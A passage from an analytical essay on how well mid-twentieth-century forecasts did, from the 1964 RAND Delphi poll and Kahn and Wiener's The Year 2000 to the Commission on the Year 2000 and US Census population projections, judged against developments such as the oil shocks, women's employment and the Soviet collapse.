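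Across all the repeated questions, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size. It was still about as long as the time from the poll to the median forecast date. For example, forecasts with a median of 2000, 36 years ahead, had quartiles of about 1988 and 2024 on average.

Early experiments gave mixed results on whether reaching a consensus made answers more accurate. Brown describes a RAND test that used almanac questions with known answers. The group that saw feedback between rounds reached a sharper consensus than the group that did not, but its answers were no more accurate. Dalkey ran a similar test with ten graduate students and found their second-round answers more accurate than their fourth-round ones, perhaps because the students were tired. But Brown also reports an experiment by Robert Campbell in which business students forecast sixteen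 economic series, and the Delphi groups did better than the groups that talked face to face. All three tests used questions the organisers had chosen, so none shows whether Delphi can find questions the organisers missed.

One objection to the method was that reporting medians counts against a lone forecaster who turns out to be right. Gordon and Helmer called this "not entirely unjustified" for their own experiment (p. 60). They thought they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons, even if it took another round, and that they might then have kept some of the items they rejected early. That could have kept the pocket computer in the poll. It would have helped less with oil, pollution or women's work, which the panels had little occasion to raise.

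### The authors' defence

Gordon and Helmer presented the exercise as an experiment in method and said its outcome was "in no way spectacular" (p. 1). They wrote that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover the unexpected and had to concentrate on estimating dates for developments that could be extrapolated from the present (p. 2). They did not claim that the forecasts were reliable. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) was similarly modest about his forecasts for 2000, which he offered mainly to illustrate a discussion of how forecasting shapes society.

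This is a fair response to anyone who mocks the lunar base, but a weaker defense of the omissions, because the authors also expected planners to use the results. They hoped the forecasts would "lessen the chance of surprise" (p. vi), and they drew warnings from them about war, the distribution of resources, automation and genetic control. The growth of environmental law and women's employment could also have been extrapolated from conditions in 1964, which was the task the authors had set themselves.

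Others were harsher about the method itself. In *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a follow-up with contributors to a separate Delphi poll from 1969. The poll's forecasts had proved too optimistic, and many of the contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

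By 1977 Helmer had conceded that forecasters had failed to foresee important developments, such as the OPEC oil embargo. He thought people should judge long-range forecasting by whether it separates uncertainty that more work could remove from uncertainty that nobody can avoid. The 1964 poll did this only for the items on its lists. The quartiles show how far the experts disagreed about when a listed event would happen, but Gordon and Helmer did not estimate how much they had left off the lists.

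## Kahn and Wiener's "The Year 2000", 1967

In *The Year 2000* (1967), published three years after the RAND poll, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described a future without major surprises and listed the surprises they were setting aside. Kahn was a physicist known for his studies of nuclear war at RAND. He co-founded the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, in 1961 and turned to the long-term future in the mid-1960s. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the book brought together five years of the institute's work, and quotes a biographer of Kahn who called the book the most important work in its field.

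Kahn and Wiener wrote for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' commission on the year 2000. They condensed their book, *The Year 2000*, into a 28-page article for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the academy's journal, *Daedalus*.

### How Kahn and Wiener built the forecast

Kahn and Wiener started from a "basic multifold trend" of thirteen connected changes in Western society, most of which they traced back hundreds of years. The first on their list was an increasingly "sensate" culture, the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's term for one that is worldly, practical and pleasure-seeking. Others included the accumulation of scientific knowledge, industrialisation, rising affluence, population growth, the move to cities, a growing capacity for mass destruction, and a shift of jobs away from farming and mining. They thought all thirteen would very probably continue until 2000,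 though some might level off later.

Kahn and Wiener then divided the century into thirds and looked at what had surprised people in the first two. Someone forecasting in 1900 would have had to anticipate the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the rise of communism and the Great Depression. A forecaster in 1933 would have had to anticipate another world war, the end of the European empires and a Chinese atomic bomb. They concluded that probably no person or research group at either date would have predicted most of these events. This is an informal estimate that the coverage rate is very low for forecasts with the same 33-year horizon as their own.

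Kahn and Wiener also projected population, economic output and other measurable quantities to 2000. They chose extrapolations that fitted the multifold trend and the expectations of the time, and called the result a surprise-free projection, one that "seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". They calculated that existing growth rates would give a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000, but they expected 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

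A surprise-free future can be the most likely single future and still be unlikely. Suppose ten independent surprises each have a 20% chance of happening within 33 years. The chance that none of them happens is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Any other exact combination is less likely, and the chance that one particular surprise happens and the other nine do not is under 3%. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a 33-year period without many political and technological surprises would itself be very surprising, though they did not make this calculation.

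Kahn and Wiener called the detailed version of the projection the Standard World, and added eight "canonical variations". Two describe a more integrated world, with more consultation between nations and some arms control. Three describe a more inward-looking world, almost as peaceful and prosperous but with little coordination. The other three describe a troubled and violent world, but without a large war between the main powers. Within each group of three, the variations differ in whether communism has lost its force, democracies have lost their morale, or Europe or Japan has become more dynamic. All eight stay close to the surprise-free projection and, like it, assume fairly steady growth in every major economy, free movement of trade by sea, and few if any changes to the borders of long-established states.

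### One hundred innovations

The best-known part of the book is a list of 100 technical innovations. Kahn and Wiener thought most readers would regard the first 25 as progress. They called the next 25 controversial because these might spread nuclear weapons, reduce privacy or give governments too much power over individuals. They included the last 50 partly to show how easily anyone could compile such a list. The entries vary in precision, from a small battery-operated television costing less than $20 to "new techniques in adult education".

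Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge the hundred items independently. As Muehlhauser describes the method, the experts used a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen
4. "Oops": simply wrong
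5. "What?": short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight scores for each item and counted the forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed.

| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
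| Direct broadcasts from satellites to homes | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers and masers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

The averaging rule can produce odd results. If seven judges answer "Okay" and one answers "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. If four answer "Bingo" and four "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. The judges also differed greatly in how many of the hundred forecasts they accepted. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Even the low score for nuclear explosives is debatable, since the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred for civilian purposes before it stopped in 1988.

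Still, the overall result seems fairly robust. The futurist Andy Hines, who had worked with Albright, expected a higher score and went through the list himself. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25% had come close.

### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright sorted the items into nine fields, and about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right. In every other field, including transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace, 50% or less were right, according to Bell Labs' summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Computers and communication therefore raised the overall average. If that field had twenty of the hundred items, for example, sixteen of them would have been right, leaving 29 right among the other eighty, or 36%.

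Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. The technologies behind computers and communication were becoming steadily more capable and cheaper. Greater capability made more complex products possible. Lower costs made it easier to experiment, so more people could learn the technology and contribute to it, which helped sustain the improvements. He advises forecasters to look for the same pattern elsewhere.

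Aviation shows that a forecast can follow a visible trend and still be wrong. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay reviewed the same list and found that few of the innovations outside electronics had happened. He argues that anyone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress in transport, materials or drugs would have expected far more than came. In 1939 people normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner. Thirty years later a jet took six hours, and in 1999 the journey was essentially the same. Kahn and Wiener expected giant supersonic jets, and gave ocean crossings by rocket in twenty or thirty minutes as an example of a spectacular innovation. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976, but in small numbers and at very high fares.

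Kay is too harsh on at least one forecast, nuclear power. He lists it among the disappointments because most electricity still came from fossil fuels, but reactors supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity in 2000, which reasonably counts as "widespread use".

A narrower version of Albright's explanation can account for aviation. Aircraft had become faster for decades, but supersonic ones were expensive to develop and run, and only a few companies could build them. Computer chips became both better and cheaper, and thousands of firms could find uses for them. This distinction is sensible, but it was harder to draw in 1967. Gordon Moore had published his observation that the number of components on a chip was growing only two years earlier. He based it on a handful of data points and projected it only as far as 1975. Aviation had progressed for more than sixty years, so a forecaster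 who trusted the longer record would have chosen the wrong field.

Steady improvement also happens outside computing. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* describes a comparison of 62 technologies in which information technologies improved fastest, but many energy technologies also improved exponentially, and solar cells did so very quickly. Kahn and Wiener did not include solar cells among their four examples of new power sources for fixed installations, although Bell Laboratories had demonstrated a practical one in 1954. The omission hardly affected their forecast for 2000, when solar power still supplied a negligible share of electricity. A forecaster following Albright's advice would have watched solar cells, but would not necessarily have predicted when they would become important.

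Some of the computing forecasts were probably also easy. By 1967 large firms already used computers, satellites carried telephone calls, and engineers had been finding uses for the laser since 1960. Without a baseline from 1967, no one can say how much of the 80% reflects foresight. The several hundred forecasts that Mullins's team scored allow only a rough comparison.

### How confident the authors were

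A hit rate of 45% is poor only if Kahn and Wiener expected a much higher one. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. If so, they were extremely overconfident, more so than untrained subjects in psychology experiments, who tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general knowledge questions.

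Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, because he finds it hard to believe that anyone expected nearly all of such a radical list to come true. Perhaps Kahn and Wiener meant that 90 to 95 of the items each had a "great likelihood" of coming true, with a probability between 65% and 90%. They would still have been overconfident. Ninety items with a 65% chance each should produce 58 or 59 successes, even if the other ten all fail.

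He prefers the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely but important possibilities". Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which gives a range of probabilities from 17% (five to one against) to 83% (five to one in favour). If every item among the hundred was more likely than every item among the 25, each of the hundred must have had a chance above 83%.

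That argument depends on a strict comparison between individual items, but Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that the 25 were less likely as a group. A group averaging 50% would be substantially less likely than one averaging 75%, even if the two overlapped somewhat. Their wording in Daedalus doesn't settle the matter. They wrote that innovation "will almost certainly occur" in the hundred areas, which supports Muehlhauser, but in the list's heading they called the innovations only "likely". Predicting innovation in an area is also a weaker claim than predicting success, since researchers can develop new methods of influencing the weather without ever controlling it. Only this very loose reading would clear Kahn and Wiener of overconfidence, and it would leave the list with little content.

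### Five decisive developments

The hundred items concern technology, but Kahn and Wiener also made projections about economies, governments and society. The codes below, based on the condensed article, show how far those projections covered five later developments: the oil shocks, the rise in women's employment, growing concern about environmental limits, China's growth and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

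*The Year 2000* did not forecast the oil shocks. Kahn and Wiener expected rich countries to depend less on cheap or convenient raw materials, rather than to suffer desperate shortages. Their list of a hundred innovations mentions oil once, in an entry on extracting it from shale. Six years after the book appeared, Arab exporters cut supplies, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. In *Hudson Standard World #1*, an updated projection, Kahn and Martel (1974) called this "a shattering experience of broken expectations". Even then, they expected the world economy to grow somewhat faster between 1975 and 1985 than its post-war average of roughly 5% a year, unless there was a severe depression or long recession. It grew by little more than 3% a year.

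The multifold trend covers which kinds of work people do, but it also leaves out the entry of millions more women into paid work. The list of innovations includes more mechanised housekeeping and, like the RAND poll, cheap and reliable birth control, but Kahn and Wiener did not connect either with women's employment.

Environmental limits are *misjudged*. One entry mentions new techniques for preserving or improving the environment. Another cites rising atmospheric carbon dioxide as an example of a change to the whole environment, which is notable for 1967. But Kahn and Wiener drew no conclusions from it, and none of their thirteen long-term changes concerns pollution or natural limits. The 1974 version of the multifold trend had sixteen parts, including "macro-environmental issues" such as the constraints of a finite planet. Kahn and Martel still expected no overall environmental catastrophe,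 and thought technology and wealth could cure the problems they created.

China's growth is *misjudged* in an unusual way, because Kahn and Wiener described it quite accurately in a list of surprises they left out of their forecast. The list includes "an economically dynamic China, with 10 per cent annual growth rate", and the Chinese economy grew by nearly 10% a year from 1978 to 2000. Kahn and Wiener had noticed that Chinese communities prospered almost everywhere outside China and that several neighbouring economies seemed able to grow at about 8%. Even so, they thought China's return to its former eminence was unlikely or at best an open question.

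Kahn and Wiener expected China in 2000 to be among the countries with an output of $200 to $600 per person, in 1965 dollars. The actual figure was roughly $200 at market exchange rates. But they were wrong about how fast China would be growing by then, which mattered more for the decades that followed.

The Soviet collapse is *absent*. The Standard World includes a Soviet Union of 350 million people with an "early postindustrial" economy. The communist movement has weakened in two of the variations, but the assumption of stable borders applies to all eight. Patheos' *What will life be like . . . in the year 2000?* (2017), a reader's account of the book, reports that Kahn and Wiener expected the Soviet Union to remain communist, become less of a threat and allow its allies some independence. They also expected East Germany to survive, with more legitimacy than it had in 1967, according to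 Kirkus Reviews' *Toward the Year 2000*. A generous judge could code the loosening of the Soviet bloc as misjudged, but the end of the Soviet state is a different event.

By 1974 Kahn had come closer to predicting the Soviet collapse. He and Martel mentioned the possibility of a "disintegrating U.S.S.R.", citing a book by the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik. In a footnote they described about half of Soviet territory as colonised. They argued that a parliamentary government could never hold the country together and that the state needed a secret police. This is a fair description of what happened after Mikhail Gorbachev allowed contested elections in 1989. But they mentioned disintegration only briefly, among other possibilities, and their main projection for 1985 placed the Soviet Union just behind the United States and Japan.

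Kahn and Wiener therefore foresaw none of the five developments and mentioned but misjudged two, so their coverage rate is 40% if any mention counts and zero if they had to get the development's role roughly right. The test is hard because these are again famous surprises. Adding personal computing and the growth of East Asia outside China improves the result. The list of innovations includes home computers that would "run" the household and communicate with the outside world, although Kay says Kahn and Wiener expected only terminals connected to a central machine. They also expected South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong to become mass-consumption societies and put Japan in the richest group. If both additions count as foreseen, coverage rises to two out of seven, or four out of seven if any mention counts.

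### The reply that they were not predicting

Kahn and Wiener wrote in the book that they were not trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. In Daedalus they suggested that a sceptical reader could use the surprise-free projection as a standard for comparison and disagreement. At a meeting of the commission, Kahn argued that someone who describes a future world and gets it wrong bears less responsibility than someone who recommends a policy. In *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, a recorded talk in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said that he and his colleagues did not yet do such studies well enough to trust the resulting guidance.

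This is a good defence of the Standard World, which Kahn and Wiener said would probably not happen in full, but a poor defence of the hundred innovations, because saying that something will "almost certainly" occur is a prediction.

If the eight variations in "The Year 2000" were meant to set out a range of possible futures, it is fair to judge them by whether they included the changes that mattered. They differ mainly in arms control, cooperation between states and the strength of communism or democracy, which were familiar concerns to a nuclear strategist. None explores a sudden rise in the price of oil, a change in who does paid work, or limits on pollution, and more scenarios of the same kind would not have filled those gaps.

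The surprises that Kahn and Wiener excluded came closer to what happened. Besides China growing by 10% a year, they included revolution, economic stagnation and new mass movements, all of which occurred somewhere in the world between 1967 and 2000. Most of these categories are very broad, however, and Kahn and Wiener did not estimate how likely each surprise was or work out its consequences in the article. A planner could not tell from it how seriously to take rapid growth in China, for example, or what to do about it.

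## Scholars' forecasts of society, 1967 and 1968

The issue of *Daedalus* that carried Kahn and Wiener's article was the first publication of the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up to anticipate the problems of American society. The sociologist Daniel Bell chaired the Commission, and the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, funded it. Lawrence Frank, a social psychologist, had proposed it in January 1964. Frank had contributed to *Recent Social Trends*, the survey Ogburn directed for President Hoover, and hoped the Commission would work out a new political philosophy. Bell had a more practical aim. He was appalled that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had "discovered" poverty and air pollution as if nobody had described them before.

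### How the Commission chose its topics

A small planning group drew up fifteen themes in October 1965, including bureaucracy, energy resources, the use of leisure and the place of black Americans in society. After the first full meeting later that month, the Commission grouped its questions under five headings: government, values and rights, intellectual institutions, the life cycle of the individual, and the international system. Bell put questions to members and outside scholars and asked them to speculate freely. They wrote roughly sixty papers, which the Commission discussed in February 1966. Daedalus printed a selection, with edited transcripts of both meetings.

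This scope was much wider than that of RAND's 1964 poll, which members received as background reading. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that RAND's panels on social and political subjects had mostly predicted that recent trends would continue. The science panel had predicted developments, such as genetic control, that might reverse those trends.

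In 1968 the New York Review of Books counted forty-odd contributors, three-quarters of them social or natural scientists, and complained, not quite correctly, that there were no politicians or engineers. Senator Joseph Clark attended the second meeting, and John Pierce, an engineer who directed communications research at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, attended the first. The absence of women is a more serious gap. The lists of participants name 27 people for the first meeting and 33 for the second, all of them men.

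Bell believed that society was easier to forecast than technology. He told the second meeting that thirty-five years earlier nobody had predicted nuclear fission or the computer, whereas *Recent Social Trends* had described problems of poverty, education and health that still existed. He expected most social change to come from the spread of existing privileges. His rule, which he named after Alexis de Tocqueville, was that in a society committed to equality, the many will demand tomorrow what the few have today. His main example was college, which 14% of young Americans attended in 1939 and 42% in 1965.

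The rule is useful, but Bell's evidence for it is thin, because predicting that a country will still have poor people in 35 years takes little foresight. The political scientist Fred Iklé raised a harder problem at the first meeting. He said that old predictions are often wrong "in their selection of what is important" as well as about what will happen.

### Terminals, pocket telephones and files

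Bell expected a national "computer-utility system" by 2000, with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices connected to giant central computers. People would use it to consult libraries, order goods and pay bills. Fulford (1999), in *Robert Fulford's column about Daniel Bell's Toward the Year 2000*, credits him with glimpsing the internet but says he should have written tens of millions of terminals. About 44 million American households were online in 2000. Bell had the uses right, but his number was about a thousand times too low. He also thought the system would affect organisations and intellectual life more than daily life, so *misjudged* is probably the fairest code.

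Pierce considered only inventions that already existed but that industry had not yet fully applied. Ogburn's committee had used much the same method in 1937, with poorer results. Pierce expected offices to send each other text as easily as they made telephone calls, computers to search and correct documents, and people to ask distant machines about weather, hotels and shops. He also thought cheap miniature circuits could make pocket telephones possible. Nearly all of this was in use by 2000. But like von Kármán's Air Force advisers, Pierce worked for an organisation that could build what he described.

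In his essay, Pierce revives the idea of a newspaper delivered by facsimile, this time on microfilm. The idea was older than he may have realised. Bell's introduction to the same volume lists it among the gadgets that forecasters had promised and everyone had forgotten.

The best forecast of social effects came from Harry Kalven, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who wrote about privacy. He expected that by 2000 it would be technically possible to keep anyone under constant surveillance, and that governments, employers, insurers and estranged spouses would all use the technology. Lenders and welfare agencies would press people to disclose their habits. Officials might combine tax, school and police records into a file on every citizen, and society would lose "its benign capacity to forget". He also suggested, years before reality television, that invading people's privacy might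 become a form of entertainment. Wise found that Americans of an earlier generation had predicted machines more accurately than their social effects, but Kalven's forecast shows that a specialist asked about effects can sometimes predict them well.

### The change in women's lives

Time's *Can The Millennium Deliver?* credits the Commission's reports with foreseeing the growth of services, genetic engineering and threats to privacy. It also says Bell later conceded that the reports did not mention the dramatic change in the role of women. The number of American women with jobs rose from about 27 million in 1967 to about 64 million in 2000.

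The anthropologist Margaret Mead devoted her whole essay in Daedalus to the roles of men and women, so either Bell conceded too much or Time paraphrased him loosely. She described an American way of life based on early marriage, a separate house for every couple and an education that prepared girls mainly for homemaking, and called it a massive failure. One possible replacement was a society with smaller families and more childless marriages, which would give girls and boys a similar education and expect the same economic contribution from both. She wrote that men would feel threatened "as women move out of the home into a wider world", and warned that a religious or ideological counter-revolution might then try to limit sexual freedom and turn women back towards the home. Smaller families, women's careers and an organised backlash were all part of American life by the early 1980s. Fulford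 is therefore wrong to say that the new feminism was invisible to every writer in the book, including Mead.

She offered this as one possibility among several and said nobody could predict which would happen. She also thought alarm about overpopulation might drive the change, but better-paid jobs, reliable contraception and laws against discrimination probably did more to cause it. A strict judge could therefore code her essay as *misjudged*, but *absent* would clearly be wrong.

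Bell's self-criticism is fairer as a criticism of the Commission's agenda. None of the fifteen themes concerned women, although Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique*, a best-selling account of the frustrations of American housewives, had appeared in 1963. Bell's own rule about privilege also pointed towards the change, but he applied it to trade unionists, black Americans and students, and apparently did not ask what women would demand once they saw what men had.

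The omission affected other forecasts. Kahn told the second meeting that a simple extrapolation of working hours gave a norm of 1,100 hours a year by 2000, with thirteen weeks of holiday. He said that so much leisure could be catastrophic for Americans. The average American worker worked about 1,800 hours in 2000. With many more wives in paid work, the typical married couple worked more hours in total than in 1967 and had less leisure.

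### Pool's Soviet crisis

Pool's essay in Daedalus contradicts Fulford's further claim that it occurred to nobody in the book that the Soviet empire could collapse before 2000. Pool wrote an imaginary history of the world from 1965 to 2015, choosing at each step the event he thought more likely than any equally detailed alternative. He warned that the history as a whole was certain to be wrong.

In Pool's history, strikes, dissident periodicals and a split in the bureaucracy bring the Soviet Union close to revolution around 1980. The Communist Party is in effect abolished or breaks up, Moscow loses its hold over Eastern Europe, and East and West Germany try to unite. Apart from the date, this is a good outline of what happened from 1989 to 1991. But Pool did not forecast the end of the Soviet Union. In his history, Western pressure stops German unification, and the Soviet state remains strong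 enough to seize Manchuria from China in 1990.

In the same essay, Pool predicted that the fighting in Vietnam would peter out in about 1967, in what most objective observers would call a substantial American victory, and that Lyndon Johnson would win re-election in 1968. He expected India to have a nuclear weapon in 1975, one year later than its actual first test, but he also wrongly expected Egypt, Germany, Japan and Algeria to acquire them by 1995. A reader in 1967 had no way to tell which of these forecasts deserved attention.

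Another contributor, Eugene Rostow, a law professor who later joined the State Department, thought it "not fantastic" that Eastern Europe and even Russia might become part of Europe again. Kahn described a colleague's three scenarios, in which the Soviet Union stagnated, withdrew from Eastern Europe or came under the control of impatient young reformers. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, also a contributor, expected the American system of world order to be disintegrating by 2000. In that year, the United States was the only superpower.

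The preface says that the Commission would never think to speak with a single voice. This complicates any measure of how many developments the volume covered, because twenty writers with twenty futures are more likely than one writer to include the right one. The volume did fairly well on both women and Eastern Europe if a single contributor's mention is enough. But a government that read it would probably have prepared for neither.

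### The revival of markets

The leading contributors agreed much more closely about markets, and they were wrong. Bell expected a "communal society" in which people bought more goods jointly and made more decisions through politics than through the market. The political scientist Karl Deutsch thought the public sector might grow from about 30% of advanced economies to 40–50%. He expected people to resist high income taxes less as they became richer, and he expected rich countries to give 5% or even 10% of their income to poor ones.

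Deutsch was roughly right about the size of government. Public spending was about 40% of output in the average rich country in 2000. But from the late 1970s, voters and politicians turned against further growth in government. Californians capped their property taxes in 1978, and the top rate of US federal income tax fell from 70% to just under 40%. Governments from Britain to China began to rely on markets for decisions that officials used to make. Foreign aid from rich countries was about 0.2% of their national income. The role of markets counts as *misjudged*, because Bell and Deutsch both discussed it but expected it to shrink.

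At the first meeting, Pierce had suggested instead that people had adapted quickly to the things they wanted, such as television and mobile homes, "almost in spite of our institutions and our government". Bell replied that nobody can buy a personal share of clean air, and that the new problems all called for collective action. He had a point about pollution, but he used it to dismiss the possibility that individual buyers would matter more in the rest of the economy.

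In 1968, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books found it astonishing that so many essays on the forces shaping the future ignored capitalism. Yet the same reviewer speculated that markets would weaken, because affluence might leave too few people willing to do dull work for wages, and society would then need non-market ways of filling jobs.

### "Toward the Year 2018"

*Toward the year 2018* (1968) is a shorter book about a more distant date. The Foreign Policy Association, which promotes public discussion of world affairs, published it to mark the Association's fiftieth anniversary, and assigned each field to specialists instead of asking a group to settle on common questions. Most of the book's 13 chapters are about a technology or a natural resource. *Tomorrow's world* (Pool, Kahn and colleagues, 1968) reprinted four of them, on social science, the world economy, weapons and the oceans.

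Pool, Kahn, Wiener, Pierce and the oceanographer Roger Revelle took part in Bell's project and then wrote for the new book. The two volumes are therefore not independent evidence of what scholars of the time could foresee.

Anthony Oettinger, a computing pioneer at Harvard, wrote the chapter on educational technology. Pota (2019) quotes him as expecting that anyone, anywhere would have ready access to libraries and collections of recorded lessons. Oettinger was more cautious about institutions and thought schools would carry on "pretty much" unchanged for another ten years. Pota considered even that too optimistic, because the classroom of 2019 still looked very similar to that of 1968.

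Oettinger's caution held up better than an essay the psychologist George Miller had published in Daedalus the previous year. Miller described a school in Palo Alto, California, where children worked at their own pace on terminals connected to a central computer. He thought such systems could make schools look very different by 2000. By then almost every American public school had an internet connection, but most pupils still sat in a class with one teacher.

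How a forecast is coded can depend heavily on which text is used, as Pierce's chapter on communication shows. Siljak, in *What did 2018 look like in 1968?*, finds no mobile phones in the chapter and counts them as something Pierce failed to foresee, but Pierce had written about pocket telephones a year earlier. Siljak also says that none of the book's social scientists predicted the fall of the Soviet Union, but one of them, Pool, had come close in 1967.

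### Right machines, wrong effects

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore reviewed the 1968 book in *The New Yorker* fifty years later. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* quotes her conclusions that most of the machines the contributors expected now exist, and that most have had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". In WSHU's radio interview *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago*, she added that the contributors, all men, had thought the machines would be wonderful. She thinks many of them now contribute to the problems they were supposed to solve.

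Lepore based this verdict on reading the book and did not score each forecast. The first half of the verdict is plausible, although the book also predicted a universal language and control of the climate. But fifty years is a generous deadline, because a forecast that fails at first can still come true later. Pierce expected the Picturephone, a telephone with a small screen, to become hugely popular worldwide in the early 1970s. Siljak explains that it failed because it was expensive and because buyers knew few other people who had one. Video calls became common only after Skype and similar programs reached home computers in the 2000s, so a judge would have marked the forecast wrong in 1980 but right in 2018.

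The second half is harder to assess because some contributors anticipated almost no consequences. Pierce wrote that he could not guess what the new communications would do to the world. Pool described a machine in detail and asked the obvious question about it, but declined to answer.

In "The Coming Revolution in the Study of Man", Pool predicted that by 2018 it would be cheaper to store information in a computer than on paper, and that tax, school, hospital, bank and job records would sit on computers that could communicate with each other. A researcher at a console could then tabulate the purchases of people with low IQs who had an unemployed relative. Pool was thinking mainly of the effect on social science. He wondered whether the researcher would have the legal right to combine records in this way, but said that his chapter was not the place to discuss how to balance knowledge and privacy.

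Computer storage did become cheaper than paper, and organisations did move these records onto connected computers. But American laws on school records (1974) and medical records (1996) made it hard for Pool's researcher to combine them. Much of the most valuable data came instead from search engines and social networks, which were not on Pool's list. They offered free services, recorded what people looked up, read and liked, and sold advertisers the chance to reach them. By 2018 Google and Facebook took more than half of US spending on digital advertising. That year the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users.

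Pool foresaw the machine and what it could do, but he misjudged who would use it most and why. Lepore overgeneralizes when she argues that people built such systems without worrying much because they assumed that someone would have found the answers by 2018. Kalven was worried in 1967, and so were many members of Congress, which passed a Privacy Act in 1974. The Act addressed a real danger, but it mainly restricts what federal agencies may do with personal records and leaves most private companies alone.

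Pierce's forecast for cable television went wrong in a different way: he predicted its effect but got the direction wrong. In 1967 cable was mainly a way to improve reception in remote areas. Pierce called it "the wave of the future" and expected it to give every town as many channels as Los Angeles or New York. By 2000 about two-thirds of American homes with a television had cable. But he also called television the greatest unifying force ever to act on man, one that made it hard for differences in dialect, interest or attitude to persist, and he thought it could remain so.

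Television unified the country partly because most viewers had only a few channels. In the late 1970s about 90% of the prime-time audience watched one of three networks, but by 2000 only about half did. A cable channel could support itself with subscriptions and advertising even if its audience was small, so companies started channels for particular tastes and, from 1996, for particular political views. Pierce had written in the same essay that mass communication has to aim at majorities or large minorities and that cable would multiply the number of channels, but he did not ask whether more channels would make it possible to aim at smaller audiences.

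## Population, energy and resource forecasts, 1930s to 1970s

The contributors to the scholarly volumes of 1967 and 1968 mostly relied on judgement. Population and energy forecasters had decades of measurements and explicit methods for projecting them, so their record shows whether quantitative forecasting makes forecasters less likely to miss important developments.

### The baby boom and the fall in births

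Demographers project a population by dividing it into age groups, applying birth, death and migration rates to each group, and using the result for one year as the starting point for the next. The method is accurate if the rates are right. Stevenson, Clark and colleagues explain in *Don't Panic*, a 2025 briefing, that demographers usually start from current rates and recent trends, which works well until people change their behaviour.

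Birth rates in the 1930s were low, and most experts expected them to stay low. In 1933 Ogburn's committee on social trends, whose foresight Bell later praised, forecast that the US population would reach 145 to 190 million during the century, probably nearer the lower figure. The population had passed 190 million by 1964 and was 281 million in 2000.

Demographers were slow to recognize the baby boom. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 rose from 85.9 in 1945 to 101.9 in 1946 and peaked at 122.7 in 1957, according to *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections*, the Bureau's 2002 review of its own forecasts. Many demographers thought the first jump was only couples catching up after the war. According to Stevenson and colleagues, even the highest of the Social Security Administration's four 1946 projections was too low by 1950. The Census Bureau's 1947 forecast put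 population growth in its fifth year at about half the actual rate.

After 1957 the birth rate fell, reaching 65.2 in 1976, and the Bureau made the opposite mistake. In its forecasts from 1963 to 1972, it assumed that women would keep having families close to baby-boom size. The 1963 and 1966 forecasts overestimated births by more than 40% on average over their longer horizons. Holding the starting year's birth rate constant would have been more accurate than every birth forecast the Bureau made in those years.

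These figures are slightly unfair to the Bureau, which published four alternative series at the time without naming a preferred one. The review averaged the middle two, so the lowest series was probably more accurate. Assuming a constant rate does not always make forecasts more accurate either, because forecasters in the 1930s assumed roughly constant rates and missed the baby boom.

Surveys that asked women how many children they expected to have also supported the Bureau's assumption. But women's plans changed in the 1960s and 1970s, as they married later, gained access to the pill and took paid work in much larger numbers. The RAND panels and Kahn and Wiener had left out women's employment altogether, and the same oversight probably contributed to the error in the birth forecasts.

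Gilman argues in *The Future Has No Data* that any projection of more than a few decades depends on the choices of women not yet born, and he calls such projections ideological documents. That is a fair warning about forecasts for 2100, but it does not excuse the errors of the 1960s, because most of the women who had babies in 1975 were already at school in 1963.

Until the mid-1980s, the Bureau's forecasts left out undocumented immigrants, whose numbers rose sharply in the 1970s. By a forecast's twentieth year, predicted net immigration was on average only half the actual number.

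### Assumption drag

The political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. His main finding was that a forecast's accuracy depended more on its core assumptions than on its method (*Forecasting*, Ascher, 1978). Core assumptions are the forecaster's basic beliefs about the conditions in which a trend will develop, such as that energy will stay cheap or that couples will want three children. A method only works out what those assumptions imply. If forecasters assume that couples will want three children and couples want two, they will predict too many births whether they use a complex model or extend a line on graph paper.

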